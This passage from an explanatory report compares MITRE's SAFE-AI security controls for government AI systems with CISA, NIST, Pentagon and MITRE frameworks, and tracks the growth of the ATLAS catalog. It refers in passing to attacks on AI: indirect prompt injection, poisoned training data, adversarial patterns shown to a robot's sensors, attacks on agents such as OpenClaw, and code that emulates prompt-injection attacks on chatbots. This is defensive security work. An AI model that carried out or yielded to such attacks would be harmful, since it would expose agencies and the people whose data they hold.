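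According to CISA's *High Value Asset Control Overlay* (2021), a system can qualify as a high-value asset because its information is valuable to the government or its adversaries, because an agency can't perform its essential functions without it, or because it is critical to the security of civilian government as a whole. A large database of tax records could plausibly qualify for the first reason. The overlay doesn't apply to national security systems, which follow their own standards, but agencies may use all or part of it for less critical civilian systems.

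CISA chose the overlay's controls from experience, including more than 50 assessments of high-value assets after the first version came out in 2017. The controls aren't specific to AI, but some would help with the chatbot. The overlay includes boundary protection (SC-07) and nine of its extensions, one of which is for preventing data from leaving the system without permission. SAFE-AI's row on indirect prompt injection doesn't include SC-07.

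The overlay has a short passage on AI, which mentions that attackers could corrupt training data. But CISA writes that AI's risks "are not unique to AI", while SAFE-AI starts from the premise that existing frameworks don't fully cover those risks. They differ partly because CISA was writing almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

SAFE-AI doesn't explain how to combine the overlay with its own 100 controls, and it reprints only the overlay's control codes, so readers need CISA's document to see what each control involves. Agencies don't have to follow the overlay, at least according to CISA's *High Value Asset Control Overlay Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers the first version and calls it technical guidance. CISA has since moved the overlay's page to its archive, with a warning that archived material may not reflect current policy. An agency with a high-value asset should ask CISA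 what applies now before copying the codes into a security plan.

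## How was SAFE-AI received, and what has been issued since?

SAFE-AI has drawn summaries and recommendations but little public scrutiny, so its reception is weak evidence that its tables work. MITRE hosts the report, by Kressel and colleagues, on its ATLAS website, where people reading about attacks on AI are likely to come across it. A compliance website posted a copy in July 2025. A podcast episode called *SAFE-AI: Fortifying the Future of AI Security* summarizes the framework for security professionals, and its producers describe it as "a comprehensive guide". *The AI Threat Mitigation Playbook*, a roadmap for organizations, lists SAFE-AI among ATLAS's "critical capabilities", along with a tool for mapping threats and a scheme for sharing data about attacks anonymously.

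No federal agency appears to have said publicly that it used SAFE-AI, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of it. Agencies could be using it without saying so. They rarely publish security plans or assessment reports, which would show attackers where a system is weak, and an assessor can use a few of its interview questions without telling anyone. A test would be fairly easy to run. Two teams could assess copies of the same chatbot with the same planted flaws, one team with SAFE-AI and one without, and compare how many flaws they found.

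In December 2025, the network equipment company Cisco compared its own AI security framework with MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the risk lists of the security non-profit OWASP and other industry frameworks (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*). The comparison table does not include SAFE-AI. Cisco's framework got a "yes" on all seven dimensions, while ATLAS got a "yes" only on AI security.

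Some of these ratings look harsh. Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "no" for threats involving multiple agents and tools, although ATLAS already had an entry on compromised plugins in December 2024 and MITRE added attacks on AI agents in 2025. They gave ATLAS a "partial" for supply chains. SAFE-AI takes its taxonomy from ATLAS and could have inherited such gaps, but it has several rows of its own on supply chains.

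### NIST starts to fill the gap

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI because NIST had not adapted its control catalog to AI. NIST started to do so a few months later, in August 2025, when it released a concept paper for a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An agency could, for example, start with the Moderate baseline and add the overlay for the kind of AI it uses.

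NIST plans overlays for five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page describes:

| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume | Newest draft listed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Systems that learn from past data to predict outcomes, such as résumé screening | NISTIR 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Generative AI | Systems that create text, images, audio or video from prompts | NISTIR 8605B | None |
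| AI developers | Controls matched to NIST's existing advice on developing AI securely | NISTIR 8605C | None |
| Single AI agent | A system that plans and acts with limited human supervision | NISTIR 8605D | None |
| Multiple AI agents | Several such agents working together | NISTIR 8605D | None |

NIST's control overlay project is running late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued a 12-page outline for a workshop instead, and postponed the first full drafts to the spring. The outline is still the newest draft on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, which was updated on October 20, 2026. NIST's plan to finish the whole series in 2027, if it had the resources, now looks optimistic.

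That page also shows that NIST has renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to follow an executive order. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed the order on September 29, and it requires agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's scope is the same, and still includes software that screens résumés. NIST didn't change its older documents, so anyone looking for the overlays should search for both names.

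### Two lists of controls

NIST (2026) says in the January outline that it chooses controls by mapping the attacks in its own taxonomy to SP 800-53, working out which of those controls a Moderate system should already have, and tailoring them to the use case. Kressel and colleagues used a similar method with ATLAS. The outline doesn't mention SAFE-AI or ATLAS, and the project page doesn't mention SAFE-AI either, so it isn't possible to tell whether NIST drew on MITRE's work or developed its method independently.

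The similar methods have produced rather different lists. NIST's outline covers 11 controls and extensions in detail and proposes another 48, for a total of 59. Only 19 of these are also among SAFE-AI's 100. Another 12 extend controls that SAFE-AI lists. For example, preventing data from leaving the system (SC-07-10) extends boundary protection. The remaining 28 belong to controls that SAFE-AI's list omits.

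Some of those 28 look like real omissions from SAFE-AI, including continuous monitoring (CA-07) and output filtering (SI-15), which checks what a system produces before anybody receives it. NIST also proposes more controls for privacy, such as differential privacy (SI-19-06), which adds statistical noise so that an attacker can't easily work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. But NIST's list doesn't include tainting (SI-20) or signed components (CM-14), two of SAFE-AI's more useful additions.

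The comparison isn't quite fair, because NIST's outline covers only predictive AI and NIST says the list is incomplete. Still, two expert teams that started from the same catalog agreed on fewer than a third of NIST's choices, so an agency shouldn't treat either list as definitive.

### Least privilege in both

Least privilege (AC-06) is on both lists. SAFE-AI has the assessor ask about chat plugins and autonomy, and also which permissions each group of users has in each system element and whether any role has more permissions than it needs.

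NIST advises the organization running the system to identify the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model). It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it. Each service account should have access only to specific data sets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects these permissions to change as a system moves from training into use.

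Résumé screening, one of the two workflows in NIST's outline, shows why this is useful. The training pipeline has to read old applications and save a new model. The service that scores new applicants only has to read the finished model and each applicant's résumé. If both run under one account, an attacker who takes over the scoring service can also corrupt the training data. With separate accounts, the attacker would need to break into the pipeline too. An assessor could check this by logging in as the scoring service and trying to change a training record.

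NIST describes a good arrangement more specifically here than SAFE-AI, which covers chatbots in more detail and includes interview questions. The two work well together because an assessor could ask SAFE-AI's question and use NIST's discussion to judge the answer. NIST also fills in a few details that agencies would otherwise have to set themselves. For vulnerability scanning (RA-05), it recommends a scan when the system goes live, after any significant change to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the agency's risk assessment.

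None of this is written for a chatbot that summarizes taxpayers' letters. Such a chatbot falls under generative AI, and NIST has not listed even an outline for that category.

### The Pentagon's own guide

The closest equivalent to SAFE-AI is the Defense Department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, whose second version came out in July 2025. It supports the version of the RMF used by the department, which is now called the Department of War, and maps threats to controls for each stage of an AI system's life. The department says the guide "heavily relies" on ATLAS. The department also drew on interviews with its own experts and on its own analysis.

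System owners choose which of the suggested controls are appropriate and feasible, but they can't skip steps in the RMF. They have to document any departure from their baseline in the security plan, and any remaining risk from it goes on the list of problems to fix.

The department takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction on choosing controls for national security systems, and has required all its systems to use it since October 2023. CNSSI 1253 draws on the same NIST catalog, so AC-06 still means least privilege. But its baselines differ because it rates a system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A defense team can therefore use the control codes in SAFE-AI, but not the column that shows which controls a Low, Moderate or High system already has.

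The guide also covers two RMF steps, Categorize and Monitor, that Kressel and colleagues describe as largely unaffected by AI. For Categorize, the department recommends that system owners look at what the AI produces and decide whether the system needs a different impact level, at least whenever it comes up for reauthorization. This makes sense because AI can combine many harmless records into a sensitive summary. Monitor has its own section, as does shutting a system down at the end of its life.

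### What happened to the RMF at the Pentagon?

Two months after the guide came out, the Department of War (2025) announced a new process called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It criticized the RMF as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and said it had slowed the delivery of secure systems. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service, and dashboards show threats as they appear.

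MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, a trade press report, describes the construct as a replacement for the RMF, after months in which officials vowed to "blow up" the old process. The department's published guidance has changed less than that language suggests. The Department of War's online library lists the AI tailoring guide near six guides on fitting the RMF into different kinds of acquisition. The page is undated, but it uses the department's new name, so the library still listed RMF material after the renaming. It isn't clear how far individual programs have moved to the new process.

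SAFE-AI's threat table could still be useful under the construct. Two of the construct's ten principles are to identify the controls that matter most and to use threat-informed testing, and the table is a reasonable place to look for both controls and threats. The instructions for the Prepare, Select and Assess steps fit less well because the new phases don't match those steps one for one. The interview questions fit worst, because an interview records what a system's owner believed on one day, and the department wants to move away from such "snapshot in time" assessments.

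### Arguing that a system works

MITRE has also worked with the Pentagon's AI office on a framework with a much broader aim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers make an "assurance case" for each system, consisting of an explicit argument and the evidence for it. The main claim is always that the system, used as intended, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. The evidence can include test reports, records of where the training data came from, and legal reviews.

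The process has three phases. The developers plan how to show that the system is good enough, build the case, and then keep it up to date while the system is in use. The last phase is important because both the model and the conditions it works in can change after deployment.

Kapusta and colleagues want to combine checks that separate teams usually carry out. They describe a robot that passes both a security test for ordinary software flaws and a safety board's review of its mechanical reliability. Neither the testers nor the board considered that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by showing its sensors a specially designed pattern. SAFE-AI might have prompted the security team to think about manipulated inputs, but it has no step for working out whether the robot would then hurt someone.

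The difference also matters for an ordinary chatbot. An assessor using SAFE-AI looks up a threat and checks the controls listed beside it. In an assurance case, the agency might claim that the chatbot never shows one taxpayer's file to another, and would have to argue that its permissions, filters and test results support that claim. A missing control would be easier to notice because it would leave a gap in the argument.

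This takes more work and judgment. Kapusta and colleagues let developers choose their risk assessment methods, and leave templates and worked examples for later. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't bind any defense program. But they expect teams to reuse existing security documents as evidence, so the findings of an assessment that used SAFE-AI could go directly into an assurance case.

### ATLAS has moved on

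MITRE doesn't seem to have published a newer edition of SAFE-AI, and its list of threats is becoming outdated. The chart of ATLAS in Kressel and colleagues' report has 14 tactics and 52 different techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for September 2025, when MITRE added attacks on AI agents that it had worked out with the security company Zenity. ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques by November, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log.

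The growth has continued in 2026. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and carry out tasks without constant human oversight. The team mapped attacks on it to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers depend on and defenders should therefore try hardest to block. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE had moved ATLAS to monthly releases by May.

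SAFE-AI partly addresses agents, with a row on excessive agency and controls for plugins. But an agency that wants to cover the newer techniques has to choose the controls itself, and Kressel and colleagues provide no method for doing so. With monthly releases, the agency would have to keep updating its choices.

Much of the new ATLAS material comes from Secure AI, a similarly named project that doesn't update SAFE-AI. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, started the project in 2024. Sixteen organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.

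Secure AI may nevertheless give assessors some of the tests that SAFE-AI lacks. The project has written code that imitates attackers, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. Users can choose which model to run the code with. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks.
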